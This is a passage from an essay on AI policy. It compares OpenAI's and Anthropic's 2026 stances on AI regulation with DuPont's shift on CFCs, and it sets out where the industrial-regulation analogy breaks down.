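OpenAI's change of position in 2026 looks much like DuPont's in 1986. The Hugging Face attack gave the company new evidence of danger and made strict regulation more likely, as the ozone hole had for CFCs. OpenAI would have asked for national rules that September whether it was sincerely worried or trying to shape a law it could not avoid. It was also preparing to go public, which gave it a further reason to reassure investors.

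Anthropic supported SB 53 before these incidents, so they cannot explain its support. Its donations of about $40 million to Public First Action are stronger evidence that it wants regulation than an endorsement would be, but they do not show why. Anthropic promotes itself as safety-conscious and may expect to comply more cheaply than its rivals, which would give it the kind of advantage that Kennard described.

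Companies' positions on rules where the two motives conflict would be better evidence. We would expect a company seeking protection to want audits that cost its rivals more than itself, and to oppose a limit that stopped its own best model. We would expect a company worried about catastrophe to accept that limit even if it was ahead of its rivals, accept liability for disasters, support a strict bill while its passage is uncertain, and keep its safeguards when competitors drop theirs. OpenAI paused some internal work on its Astra model until it had stronger security, which fits concern about risk, but its support for SB 3444 fits self-protection better.

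### Where the comparison breaks down

AI companies' assets change in value much faster than those of the older industries. A coal plant's owner could gain years of income by delaying a law, while an AI developer may lose a large part of a model's value if a law delays its release. If a model would earn steady revenue for a year before rivals overtook it, a three-month wait for approval would cost a quarter of that revenue. That gives developers a strong reason to oppose licensing. A company's interests may also change within a year or two, as its lead grows or disappears, so its present position is a poor guide to its later one.

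Foreign competition is also harder to control in AI than it was with CFCs. The Montreal Protocol could limit CFCs by counting what a few chemical companies made and shipped. Anyone can easily copy an open-weight model across a border, and an American limit on training would not bind Chinese developers. Lehane called for compatible international standards partly for this reason. A developer can also cite foreign competition to oppose any national limit, as the Global Climate Coalition did when it objected that the Kyoto Protocol exempted developing countries.

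Governments also want powerful AI for themselves, whereas they had no comparable military interest in CFCs. In PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026), the lobbyist Joseph Hoefer said AI was at once an export-controlled technology, an infrastructure project, a defense-style procurement relationship and a liability question. A government that buys AI and wants it to stay ahead of China's has reason to protect the companies from regulation, but also to control what they release. In June 2026, the administration was trying to block state AI laws, but it also used export controls to halt Anthropic's Fable model over cybersecurity concerns.
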